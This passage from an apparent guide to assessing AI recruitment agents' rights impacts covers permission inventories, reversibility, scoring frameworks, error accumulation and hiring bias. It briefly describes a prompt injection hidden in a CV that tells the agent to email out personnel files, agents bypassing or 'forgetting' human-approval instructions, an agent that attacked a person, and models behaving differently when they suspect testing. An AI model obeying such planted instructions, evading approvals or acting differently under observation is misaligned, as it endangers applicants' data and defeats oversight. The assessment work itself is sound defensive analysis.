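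Excess permissions are common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more access than they needed. Agents do not reliably choose the tool with fewer privileges. Across 544 test scenarios, 6 of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, even though a less privileged one would have been enough.

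Permissions can also be more dangerous in combination. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to agents that use the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for connecting agents to tools), warns that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined powers of all its tools. The city's agent has to read documents from strangers, so someone could hide an instruction in a CV telling it to open the personnel files and email them out. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means mapping every route that untrusted material can take through the system, such as the one from the CV to the outgoing mail.

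An assessor can organise a long inventory by grouping tools into those for perceiving, reasoning and acting, as *How are AI agents used?* (2026) does in its study of 177,000 agent tools. Tools for acting have the most direct impact, but tools for perceiving also need attention, because read-only access to a calendar may reveal an employee's hospital appointments.

This kind of inventory cannot list every possible action for an agent that operates an ordinary computer and browser, because, as IMDA points out, the agent can do anything a person could do with the same equipment. The city could still list the accounts open in the browser and the websites that the network blocks. The inventory will also include many permissions that the agent never uses, but removing an unnecessary permission is usually easier than predicting what an agent will do with it.

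### List the people, including those who never applied

The most obvious people affected are applicants, their referees and the recruiters. The agent may also write to former employers, and it will have access to interviewers' calendars. Its search also affects people who have never contacted the city, whether it writes to them, finds them but passes them over, or cannot find them because they have no online profile.

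*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) shows why these people need separate treatment. It defines the system under study as:

S = (M, H, E, U)

Here M is the model, H is the surrounding software, E is the environment where the agent acts, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority to it. U doesn't include people affected by the agent's actions, because they may not have delegated any authority to it. The paper concludes that they need their own channels for being notified, contesting what happened and getting a remedy.

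A rejected applicant can get all of this in the rejection letter, if the letter mentions the agent and names someone who can review the case. People the search passed over get no letter, so the city could publish a notice listing the sites the agent searches and how to ask what data it holds. This is a weaker protection because few people will read the notice, which is a reason to limit the search itself.

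### Ask the people on the list

The AI Act's preamble encourages deployers to involve affected people but, as ECNL notes, the Act does not require it. Early on, affected people can help choose the questions and the groups to focus on. During the assessment, the city can hold interviews or workshops, and later it can ask participants whether the proposed safeguards would work. They can also take part in reviews after deployment.

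This can be a small exercise. Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025), commissioned by the UK's data protection regulator, drew on remote focus groups with 33 job seekers. The city could hold similar groups with recent applicants and show them the agent's draft messages.

People who never applied are harder to recruit. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) suggests also involving organisations that already act on affected people's behalf. The city might involve a disability group, a trade union and a charity that helps migrants find work. ECNL gives the example of welfare systems, where migrant organisations can point out problems with language, informal housing and documents that do not match. A recruitment agent could have similar trouble with an applicant whose diploma is in a former name.

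People affected by an agent can notice problems that an ordinary accuracy test would miss. In *Surveilling Suitability*, Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues (2026) spoke to 19 people with disabilities in the United States about video interviews evaluated by AI. They described four kinds of discrimination: the systems treated certain characteristics as normal, worsened the imbalance of information between applicant and employer, undermined applicants' autonomy and intruded on their privacy. Comparing selection rates might reveal that disabled applicants pass less often, but it would show little about privacy or autonomy.

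A larger European project looked at recruitment as a whole. WIDE+'s *Participatory Action Research in Europe around Algorithmic Tools in Hiring Processes* (2026) covers 167 people at increased risk of discrimination in seven countries and records what transparency, feedback and human oversight they expect. People interviewed for the same project felt powerless and frustrated, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Tackling discrimination in AI hiring tools* (2026). An engineer may see nothing wrong with an agent that rejects someone without feedback, because it worked as designed.

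Participants miss some problems too. In *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), users who audited ranked search results asked who benefits, who is excluded and who bears the burdens, which are good questions to ask about the city's candidate search. But they also overlooked problems, because users learn to look for certain kinds of error.

There is little direct evidence that participation finds harms that experts miss. *Queering the Audits* (2026) tested a structured method with 16 people from queer communities, but did not compare it with an expert-only audit of the same systems. The participants had technical backgrounds in AI and came from a single conference. It seems sensible for the city to consult people as well as test the software, and to record what each comment changed. ECNL regards consultation without influence as a sign of a weak FRIA.

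### Mark the actions that nobody can undo

IMDA's list of risk factors includes whether an agent's actions are easy to reverse. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can be moved after a mistake, with one that emails people outside the organisation.

The city should ask whether an action can be undone for the person as well as in the computer record. Staff can change "rejected" back to "under review" in seconds, but by then the applicant may have accepted another job. Moving an interview is a small matter unless the applicant has already taken a day's leave and bought a train ticket. If the agent writes to someone's work address about a vacancy, their employer may find out that the city is trying to recruit them, and no later message can undo that.

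Restoring the software from a backup can cause new harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent restored to an earlier point can repeat actions it has already taken, including payments. If the city's agent crashes at two o'clock and resumes from its state at noon, it may send the same letters again or book a second set of interviews. The city therefore needs a record of completed actions outside the agent's memory, and the software should check this record before sending each message.

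One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can turn reversibility into rules. Dayos, a business software company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before launch, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The answers put each type into one of three tiers:

- About 60% of requests, such as password resets, are low in severity and fully reversible. The agent proposes a solution, the employee accepts it or objects, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks.
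- About 30%, such as failed connections between programs, are moderately serious and partly reversible. The agent diagnoses the problem, but an engineer must approve the fix.
- About 10%, such as security changes, are severe and hard to reverse. The agent does not handle them.

The case study reports that Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no count of the agent's mistakes. The first tier also depends on the people affected noticing mistakes. An employee whose password still does not work will complain straight away, but an applicant cannot tell a mistaken rejection from a fair one. The city should therefore put rejections in a stricter tier than their effect on the database would suggest.

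### Follow an early mistake to the end

Suppose an employer advertises for a housing officer with "a degree or equivalent experience". The agent first summarises the requirements in its notes as "degree required". It then searches only for graduates and gives low scores to applicants without degrees, including someone who has managed council housing for 15 years. The rejection letters correctly state that these applicants have no degree. The agent books interviews with five well-qualified graduates, and the recruiter who checks the shortlist sees nothing wrong.

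Agents typically fail this way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent trajectories in which the first error usually came early and the symptoms appeared much later. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined 1,122 runs in which an agent made a mistake. In 69.5% of them the agent never recovered to complete the task, and in 72.6% it kept acting without correcting the error. The failures usually began with mistakes in reasoning and planning, while faulty actions were mostly later symptoms. Language models did much of the judging in this study, and the rates for a recruitment agent could be quite different.

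An assessor can trace how errors spread before deployment by planting some. The city could take a past vacancy, put a false requirement in the agent's notes and see which later steps it affects. At each step, the assessor should check whether the trajectory contained evidence against the error and whether any agent used it, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* does for failed runs. In this test, the original advertisement contradicts the notes at every step. The obvious safeguard is for a recruiter to compare the agent's list of requirements with the advertisement before the search begins. This takes a few minutes per vacancy and would protect more applicants than checking the final shortlist.

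### Set the limits

IMDA recommends restricting an agent's access, autonomy and area of impact in advance. The agent should get only the tools and data it needs, a rule known as least privilege. An organisation can reduce the agent's autonomy by making it follow a set procedure. It can limit the area of impact by, for example, running the agent in a closed environment and making sure that staff can take it offline.

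Where possible, the software's access controls should enforce these limits. A model may ignore an instruction such as "do not open personnel files", but it can't open them through an account that has no access to them. IMDA warns that instructions requiring human approval may be bypassed or "forgotten" in OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, and recommends that the system enforce approval where it can. It also advises against leaving OpenClaw agents unsupervised for long periods.

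For the city, the limits might be as follows:

- The agent has its own account, which staff can trace to a named supervisor and close without locking out a recruiter.
- It can read applications for open vacancies and a separate folder of job descriptions, but no other personnel files.
- It can see when interviewers are free, but not why they are busy.
- It can write only to the address that an applicant gave on the application form, using approved templates.
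- It can search only among people who have asked the city to tell them about jobs.

IMDA also suggests that users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. This is a sensible maximum, but a senior personnel officer may have access to almost everything, so the city still needs to work out what access each task requires. The city could also use one agent for screening and another for booking interviews, so that the agent that reads strangers' CVs cannot send mail. But the two agents would then have to exchange information, and IMDA warns that agents working together can miscommunicate or expose sensitive data.

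Staff also need a way to set limits while an agent is working. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that tools distinguish between what an agent is technically allowed to do and what the user meant it to do. It also recommends giving users separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach. If a recruiter stops the agent from emailing a former employer, the agent should not then try the company's contact form.

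X0PA, which sells recruitment software, is the IMDA example most similar to the city. Its agents match and rank candidates, and people keep control of important stages such as shortlisting and final selection. Recruiters can see the matching scores and the reasons for the ranking, and they can override both. X0PA also trains them to expect mistakes in certain cases, such as when a candidate has an unusual career path or the agent has little data about them.

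Those safeguards are reasonable, but the case study contains no results. Reviewing candidates at the shortlist can also miss people with unusual careers if they are already ranked near the bottom. The city could reduce this problem by also giving recruiters a random sample of low-ranked applications. Human approval has other weaknesses, so it should not be the only protection against any serious risk.

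### Give each risk an owner

Every serious risk needs a named person with the authority and budget to deal with it. Assigning a risk to "the personnel department" is too vague, because everyone there can assume someone else is watching it. In another of IMDA's case studies, PwC Singapore divides responsibility for a report-writing agent among the owner of the use case, the technology risk team, the developers and the staff who review the drafts.

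In the city, the head of recruitment could own the risk of unfair rejection, and the head of IT could own the risk that the agent gains excessive access. The data protection officer should advise on the risks to personal data but not own them, because the officer has to remain independent. One senior manager should answer for the whole assessment and have the power to stop the agent.

Some risks will be outside the city's control. In *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), an interview study, one professional pointed to a "power imbalance" between providers and deployers. The deployer must carry out the FRIA but may be unable to fix a problem in a more powerful provider's system. If the model scores some groups unfairly, the city's head of recruitment cannot retrain it. The owner can still require changes in the contract, switch off the scoring or recommend against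 buying the product. It makes sense to name the owners before signing the contract, while the city still has some bargaining power.

Another participant worried that a rights assessment could mean "invading some other team's scope". The city can prevent some such disputes by listing the legal, personnel and IT teams' responsibilities in the same document.

### Decide whether to deploy

*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, states that the assessment must inform the decision to deploy, not merely justify it afterwards. Assessors therefore need permission to recommend against the project, and the city must be free to follow that advice, which is difficult if it has already paid for a three-year licence.

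The decision involves weighing the remaining risks against the likely benefits, which may be smaller than the city hopes. Recruiters who used generative AI told Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) that it had made them only marginally more efficient. The researchers also found that recruiters were losing skills, which threatens their ability to oversee the technology, and that many felt pressure to adopt it. These are recruiters' own accounts, and an agent that does more of the work might save more time. The city could run a trial to measure the time saved.

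It does not have to give the same answer for all four tasks. In this example, a reasonable decision might be:

- **Booking interviews:** deploy, with a telephone number for applicants who need another arrangement.
- **Writing to applicants:** let the agent send confirmations and reminders, but have a recruiter send rejections.
- **Searching for candidates:** deploy only for people who have asked to hear about jobs.
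- **Screening applications:** do not deploy yet. Run the agent on past vacancies, without affecting anyone, and compare its choices with those of several recruiters.

Reviewers might disagree about the search, because people who sign up for job alerts may be a narrower group than the city wants to reach. Recruiters could make up for this by advertising elsewhere. If the provider refuses to separate the agent's permissions or supply records of its actions, the city should probably not deploy it.

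Starting gradually reduces the harm from mistakes. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own employees, for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It is now extending them to other agencies. The city could begin with interview bookings in one department.

Under the AI Act, public bodies will also have to publish a summary of their FRIA in an EU database. ECNL points out that banks and insurers, which must carry out FRIAs too, do not have to publish theirs.

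### Know when to start again

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the FRIA may suit agents poorly because it is done once or periodically, while an agent's behaviour may change regularly. The city can partly address this by agreeing in advance which events will reopen the assessment and which steps it will then repeat.

| Event | Example in the city | What to do again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The provider replaces the underlying model | Repeat the tests on past vacancies and the planted errors |
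| New tool | The provider adds automated video interviews | Update the tasks, inventory and affected people; consult disabled applicants |
| New permission | A manager gives the agent access to personnel files | Check what it can now combine, and whether the task needs it |
| New population | The city uses the agent to recruit 16-year-old apprentices | Reconsider the affected people, messages and safeguards |
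| Incident or complaint | An experienced applicant disputes a rejection | Trace the error and look for other people it affected |

IMDA also suggests a review when the law or the organisation's work changes, or when there are signs of declining performance. It suggests a light review for minor changes, such as refinements to the agent's instructions, and a full one for model updates or greater autonomy. However, even a short new instruction can be a major change. The personality file of the agent that attacked Shambaugh included the three-word line "Don't stand down". For the city's agent, any new instruction about whom to reject or contact should count as a major change.

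The city will not notice every event on its own, so its contract should require the provider to announce model updates early enough for testing. For tools and permissions, the city can keep a record like *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), a standard inventory of an agent's declared powers, including its credentials, memory and ability to act on outside systems. By comparing each release's record with the last, the city will catch many risky changes before they cause an incident. It will also find permissions left over from removed features, a common problem according to *MCP-38*.

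Behaviour can still change without any recorded event, for instance because misleading information has built up in the agent's memory. The city should therefore read a sample of complete trajectories every month and follow trends in errors and complaints. If it finds a serious problem, the responsible manager should suspend the task, preserve the records and contact anyone whose application the agent may have mishandled.

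## Can the risk of an agent be reduced to a score?

By the end of its assessment, the city has an inventory of tools, a list of affected people and an owner for each serious risk. A manager who has to choose between two suppliers, or decide which of forty agents to review first, will want a shorter summary. Specialists in fundamental rights law rate the harm to each right in words and refuse to combine the ratings, while developers of scoring frameworks for agents add up scores on several dimensions to get one number.

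### Rating each right separately

In the rights-based method, an assessor gives each right a rating of low, medium, high or very high, and never converts the ratings to numbers or averages them (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note issued by the European Commission's research department in May 2026, covers the method for researchers seeking EU funding. The note is explicitly not official EU guidance, so deployers don't have to use it for the FRIA that the AI Act requires.

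The method comes from a project that Mantelero led for the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT. Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)*, set out its tables and applied them to real systems. For each right, the assessor answers four questions:

- **Probability:** how likely is the harm?
- **Exposure:** how many of the people the system deals with could it reach, from a few to nearly all?
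- **Gravity:** how badly would it interfere with the right, from a minor way to a serious or irreversible one?
- **Effort:** how hard would it be for the person to recover? Correcting a form is low, a financial loss is high, and a lasting illness is very high.

One table combines probability and exposure into likelihood, and another combines gravity and effort into severity. A third combines likelihood and severity into the overall impact on the right being assessed.

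One of the cases was a university platform that predicts which students will drop out. The team's ratings were as follows:

| Right | Probability | Exposure | Likelihood | Gravity | Effort | Severity | Impact | Impact after measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Private and family life | High | Very high | Very high | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
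| Data protection | Medium | Very high | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Non-discrimination | Medium | Very high | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The team had planned to show each student's risk of dropping out as green, yellow or red, but the discussion changed the design. The team removed the students' view of their own risk because a red label could cause stress, and limited teachers to class totals so that they would not stigmatise weaker students. Only tutors kept access to individual predictions. The team also noticed that the system had no information about events such as a death in the family.

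The last column understates how much these changes helped. For three of the four rights, the team judged that its measures reduced the likelihood by one level, but the overall impact stayed at medium. A four-level scale is too coarse to show every improvement, so readers need the whole table. The team also found the risk remaining after the measures particularly hard to estimate.

Mantelero and colleagues reject an overall rating for legal reasons. A small effect on data protection does not make up for a large effect on freedom of expression, so a system with both does not have a "medium" effect on rights. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, had already criticised the scores in Canada's questionnaire and in HUDERIA, a method drawn up for the Council of Europe. The assessor can still consider trade-offs after rating each right, by asking whether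 a competing interest justifies the harm. The university team did this when it accepted some loss of privacy for the sake of education.

The method still allows one factor to offset another within a single right. In the university table, a very high likelihood of a minor intrusion on privacy gets the same rating as a medium risk of a more significant harm to dignity. Low exposure can also reduce the rating of a harm that falls on a minority. Suppose the city's chatbot interview is very hard for applicants who use a screen reader, who make up 2% of all applicants. If the city measures exposure among all applicants, exposure is low, and even a high probability gives only a medium likelihood. If the city rates disabled applicants as a separate group, exposure and likelihood are both very high. The assessor should therefore rate vulnerable groups separately, or the table will understate the harms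 that a FRIA is meant to find.

The result also depends heavily on who fills in the table. The university team left out the right to education because the platform does not restrict access to courses. Another team might well have included it, since a wrong prediction could affect how a tutor treats a student. In an interview with APDCAT, Mantelero said the result will always depend on the expert's skill and judgement. He chose four levels because people offered three or five tend to pick the middle one.

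APDCAT has since turned the method into free software (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). The program recalculates the remaining risk after each set of measures, but the organisation using it still makes every judgement.

### Adding the scores up

*AURA* is a framework for scoring an agent's individual actions. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, let a language model rate each action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as privacy, fairness and transparency, in each context where the dimension applies. People can review and correct the ratings. The framework then takes a weighted sum, called gamma:

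γ = Σⱼ uⱼ (Σᵢ pᵢⱼ sᵢⱼ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the risk of the action on dimension *j* in context *i*, pᵢⱼ is the weight of that context within the dimension, and uⱼ is the weight of the dimension. Dividing γ by the sum of the dimension weights and multiplying by 100 gives a score from 0 to 100. Under the paper's sample thresholds, the software automatically approves an action that scores below 30, applies safeguards to one that scores from 30 to 60, and refers anything higher to a person.

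Suppose the city's agent is about to email an applicant's current employer for a reference. The action scores 0.1 each for transparency, accountability and fairness, and 0.8 for privacy. The four dimensions have equal weight and one context each, so the average is 0.275 and the final score is 27.5. At that score the software sends the email, and the employer learns that the applicant is looking for another job.

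AURA has a partial answer to this problem. It also calculates how unevenly the risk is spread:

concentration = 200 × σ

where σ is the weighted standard deviation of the individual scores. The result runs from 0, when every score is the same, to 100. In the example it is about 61, which shows that one dimension accounts for most of the risk. Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend a targeted review of the outliers when the total is low and the spread is high. However, the sample thresholds look only at the total, so the city would have to program the second check itself.

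*EEFA*, published in November 2026, scores the agent as a whole. Pallikala and Hariprasad (2026), in *EEFA*, divide its behaviour into five dimensions, each with four or five criteria. A rater reads the agent's trajectories and gives 0 for each criterion that the agent violates, 1 for partial or inconsistent compliance and 2 for consistent compliance. The score for dimension *j* is:

Dⱼ = 10 × (Σᵢ sᵢⱼ) / (2mⱼ)

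where sᵢⱼ is the rating on criterion *i* and mⱼ is the number of criteria. An agent with ratings of 2, 1, 1 and 0 on the four privacy criteria has 4 of 8 possible points, so it scores 5 for privacy. The total is:

E = Σⱼ wⱼDⱼ

The weights wⱼ add up to 1. They determine how much a complete failure on one dimension can cost an otherwise perfect agent:

| Dimension | Weight | Total if the agent scores 0 here and 10 elsewhere |
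|---|---|---|
| Autonomy preservation (people keep meaningful control) | 25% | 7.5 |
| Harm avoidance | 25% | 7.5 |
| Transparency and non-deception | 20% | 8.0 |
| Privacy compliance | 15% | 8.5 |
| Accountability and traceability | 15% | 8.5 |

An agent that fails every privacy criterion therefore still scores 8.5 out of 10. An agent that reads the personnel department's sickness records, uses them for screening and quotes them in emails could get the same total as one that protects privacy but leaves no usable logs, even though the two need different repairs.

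Averaging within a dimension can conceal even more. Harm avoidance has four criteria, including awareness that an action is irreversible. An agent that gets 0 on that criterion and full marks on everything else scores 7.5 for harm avoidance and about 9.4 overall. EEFA also has no separate criterion for discrimination, which is a serious omission for a recruitment agent, although a rater could count discrimination as indirect harm.

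Pallikala and Hariprasad ask assessors to report the evidence along with the score, and warn that the score does not replace a field-specific risk analysis. They have not yet applied EEFA to any deployed agent. They plan to test it on three agents, in closed environments with invented data, and to revise it if raters cannot apply it consistently or if the scores do not separate known good and bad cases. The weights have no empirical basis so far, and a different set could reverse the ranking of two agents.

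### What a score is good for

Defenders of scoring reasonably reply that organisations must compare agents somehow. If the city gives two suppliers' agents the same tasks and rates them on the same criteria, it can compare the results more easily than two sets of expert opinions. Satta Chiris and Mishra designed their 0-to-100 scale so that an organisation can use the same thresholds for different tasks and systems.

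Fixed criteria should also make ratings easier to repeat. Pallikala and Hariprasad plan to have two trained raters independently score six existing agent tests, aiming for a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.70. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Meeting that target would be better evidence that EEFA's ratings are consistent than trusting an expert would be.

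AURA's repeatability is more doubtful. Satta Chiris and Mishra acknowledge that language models can respond differently to statements that mean the same thing. They also allow a model to create new dimensions while the agent is running, so two actions with the same score may have been scored on different dimensions.

The strongest argument for scoring is that there may be too many agents to assess each one in meetings. Mantelero and colleagues found that experienced people could complete a first round of their method in two or three meetings of three hours each. That is a modest effort for one important system, but forty agents would take 240 to 360 hours of meetings, and a panel could not meet before every email an agent sends.

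Scores are a sensible way to decide which agents people review first. The city could score all its agents, review the riskiest, and require a full review of every agent that scores below 5 on any EEFA dimension, whatever its total. The agent with no privacy protection would then go to the top of the list despite its overall score of 8.5. The decision to deploy a recruitment agent should rest on the separate ratings for each right, because excellent logs do not make up for discrimination against an applicant.

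### How errors accumulate

Both methods need an estimate of how often something goes wrong, and for an agent that depends heavily on the number of steps. If each step has a chance *p* of error and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* steps is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If errors are independent, an agent with a 1% chance of error at each step has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of making at least one error in a 50-step task, and an 87% chance in a 200-step task. To keep that chance below 5% over 50 steps, the agent can make an error in only about one step in a thousand. A supplier's claim of 99% accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the supplier states whether it refers to steps or whole tasks.

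The 40% figure assumes that errors are independent, meaning that an error at one step does not change the chance of an error at another. Agents often break this assumption, because a single misread job requirement, as in the housing officer example, can spoil every later step. If 1% of tasks go wrong at all 50 steps and the others are perfect, the error rate per step is still 1%, but only 1% of tasks contain an error. If no task has more than one error, the same error rate per step means that half of all tasks contain one. A 1% error rate per step is therefore compatible with anywhere from 1% to 50% of tasks containing an error.

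Not every error causes harm, either. A later step may correct it, and some errors, such as a typo in an internal note, may not matter. But the study of failed runs in the previous section found that agents often fail to recover from errors, so an assessor should measure final outcomes as well as individual steps.

Independence matters even more when an organisation relies on a second check. If one agent misses 5% of unfair rejections and a second agent checking its work also misses 5%, both will miss the same case only 0.25% of the time if their errors are independent. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had one agent work on a computer task for up to seven steps before a second copy of the same model took over in the same workspace. Both agents broke the safety policy about four times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. With the same fourfold increase,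 the city's two agents would both miss the same unfair rejection about 1% of the time.

A single mistake can also affect many people. An agent that misreads one vacancy may treat all 200 applicants for it unfairly, then handle the next ten vacancies correctly. An average error rate for the year would not show that the errors all came from one vacancy.

### Estimating the effect of a change from logs

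*AGENT-RISK* is a method for working out how far an organisation's records of what its agent has done can predict the effect of a proposed change. Suppose the city's agent can currently make any tool call, and the city wants to add a gate, in which a second model scores each call for risk and the software blocks any call that scores above 0.94. In a logged run with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, the gate would have blocked the third call.

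Zhao and colleagues replay each logged run up to the first point where the new rule would have acted differently. If the gate would never have blocked anything, the logged result still holds. If the gate ends the run at the block, the harm before that point still counts, and the organisation must declare how it values the unfinished task. If the gate refuses the call but lets the agent try something else, the log contains no record of what the agent would have done next. The estimate therefore has three parts:

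P(harm after the change) = P(harm, no block) + P(harm, run stopped) + P(harm, run continued after a block)

The log can supply the first part, but it can supply the second only if it records when the harm happened. In one test, leaving out that detail raised the upper bound on the harm rate from 6.4% to 15.9%. For the third part, the organisation has to find similar logged cases, calculate a best and worst case, or restore a saved copy of the agent's environment and rerun it from the point of the block.

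The researchers tried this with 7,200 logged runs and two gates that let the agent retry. "Harm" meant breaking a written safety policy in a closed test environment. They would approve a gate only if they could show that the harm rate was at most 25% and that the agent still completed enough tasks.

| | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the gate blocks something | 14% | 41% |
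| Harm rate, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate, after rerunning the blocked runs | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live tests | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |

The reruns provided enough evidence for both decisions, which the log alone did not, and they used about half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach the same decisions. A simpler method that treated every refused call as the end of the run predicted 24.45% harm for the lenient gate, and relying on that figure would have led to the wrong approval.

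The method helps less when a provider replaces the underlying model, which is probably the change the city will face most often. In the experiment, a new model reproduced none of 99 logged runs, so the old log could not be used to estimate its harm rate. The city would need to run new tests after such a change.

The replay assumes that nothing else changes, including the tools and the way the provider runs the model. The experiments used one family of fairly small models, in a command-line environment and a simulated airline booking service, and none of the agents was trying to evade oversight. The organisation also chooses what counts as harm. Zhao and colleagues assumed that a stopped run causes no further harm, but if the city's gate stops an agent halfway through an application, the applicant may never get an interview. Unless the city counts that outcome as harm, a gate that leaves applications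 unfinished could appear perfectly safe.

### How far tests predict behaviour in use

An agent that passes every test may still make serious mistakes. If the city runs the agent on 300 past applications and finds no serious mistakes, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate of serious mistakes is below about 1%, because an agent with a 1% rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). At 3,000 applications a year, that still allows for up to 30 serious mistakes. The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble the real ones.

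An agent may also behave differently when it has information about its oversight. When Zhao and colleagues mentioned the gate in their agent's instructions, the agent abandoned more tasks than they had predicted from the earlier logs. When they kept the same gate but didn't mention it, the agent's behaviour was consistent with the prediction. They conclude that test results apply to a situation only if the tests included the same signs of oversight.

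A model may pick up such signs without being told about the test. Zhao and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which models could tell a test from real use, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, found in December 2026 that a model often considered that it might be in a test. An assessor can't assume that a model that suspects a test will behave as it would in ordinary use.

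This is a problem for EEFA's planned trials, since a closed environment full of invented people could easily look like a test. The city's trial on past vacancies has a similar weakness if the closing dates are two years old. The city could update the dates and use the same instructions, tools and message formats as in real work, while preventing any letters from going out, but some signs of a test will probably remain.

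Once the agent is in limited use, the city can compare its error rate with the rate in testing. If 2% of interview bookings go wrong in testing and 6% go wrong in the first department, the test underestimated the risk, whether because the agent recognised the test or because real applicants are less predictable. Each rating in the assessment should therefore include the source of its evidence. The responsible manager can see what to check again after launch from "medium, from 300 past applications in a closed test", but not from "medium" or "8.5" alone.

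## Where does bias enter when an AI system acts?

If 2% of the city's interview bookings go wrong, the mistakes may affect all applicants equally or fall mostly on one group. Bias means that some people or firms systematically do worse for reasons unrelated to their merits. An assessor can look for bias in a scoring model's scores, but an agent makes many smaller choices before it reaches a result, and any of them can be biased.

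Suppose the city asks its agent to hire a bus driver, including the medical examination that every new driver needs. The task has eight steps at which bias could enter:

| Step | How bias could enter | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the request | The agent copies a slanted job advertisement | Models answering questions |
| Search | The search tool misses a licence mentioned late in a CV | Tests of search tools |
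| Read the results | The agent skips the middle of a long list | Agents in simulated shops and markets |
| Screen applicants | A name changes the decision | Models answering questions |
| Use what it knows about the user | The agent bargains less hard because the budget is large | Agents in simulated bargaining |
| Choose a clinic | The agent takes the first offer | Agents in simulated markets, and models answering questions |
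| Write to and about people | The agent calls women warm and men decisive | Models answering questions |
| Hand work to another agent | The other agent accepts a biased judgement | Groups of models answering questions |

In the simplest experiments, a model reads one or two options and gives a single answer. Researchers can repeat this thousands of times with one detail changed to see whether that detail affects the answer. But the model calls no tools, and its answer has no effect on anything else. Other experiments are closer to real use because they let agents search, send messages and pay in a simulated market.

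Small biases can add up over several steps. If four steps in a row each keep 95% of the men and 90% of the women, a woman's chance of getting through all four is about 81% of a man's ((0.90 / 0.95)⁴). An assessor who checked each step separately might not find any of them alarming.

### Interpreting the request

The agent starts from what the hiring manager wrote, including any bias in it. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes Sivakaminathan and Musi's study of how job descriptions affect ChatGPT's screening of CVs. Advertisements in male-dominated fields emphasised leadership and technical expertise, and ChatGPT reproduced this gendered emphasis when it evaluated candidates.

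An agent could act on the same wording in ways a chatbot cannot. It might search for "leadership" and miss the drivers who did not use the word. The safeguard in the housing officer example, comparing the agent's requirements with the advertisement, would not help here because the bias is already in the advertisement.

### Finding and reading candidates

Many search tools convert each text into a list of numbers and look for texts with similar numbers. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) found that these tools performed 15.6% worse on average when the relevant information came late in a passage. Keyword search was less affected, as were models that reread and reorder the first results. A driver who mentions a bus licence in the last paragraph could therefore be missing from the agent's results, even if the agent fairly judges the people it does find.

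An agent then has to decide which results to open. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by agents running on five models with data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more listings than people do, and a low rank hurt a listing less. But unlike people, they were least likely to open the listings in the middle. More reasoning before answering reduced this penalty for middle listings in every model that showed it.

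Longer lists can also lead to worse choices. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft project, simulated a market where customers' agents look for a business, question its agent and pay. They measured the benefit of a purchase to the customer as:

U = V × F − P

Here V is the value of having the need met, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. In a market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, when the researchers gave the agents 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from.

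If the city's agent handled a list of 200 applicants the same way, most of them would have little chance regardless of their qualifications. This is an inference from restaurants, but the city could check it by shuffling the list and seeing whether the agent still picks the same people.

### Screening applicants

Economists have long studied discrimination by sending employers matched applications under different names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied this method to 14 language models, using about 6,000 real entry-level vacancies in the United States. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name, one distinctively Black and one distinctively White, and had it answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for each profile.

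The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, chose only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference is 2.12 percentage points ((953 − 443) / 24,024), slightly more than the 1.6-point gap that a 2022 field experiment found among large US employers. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

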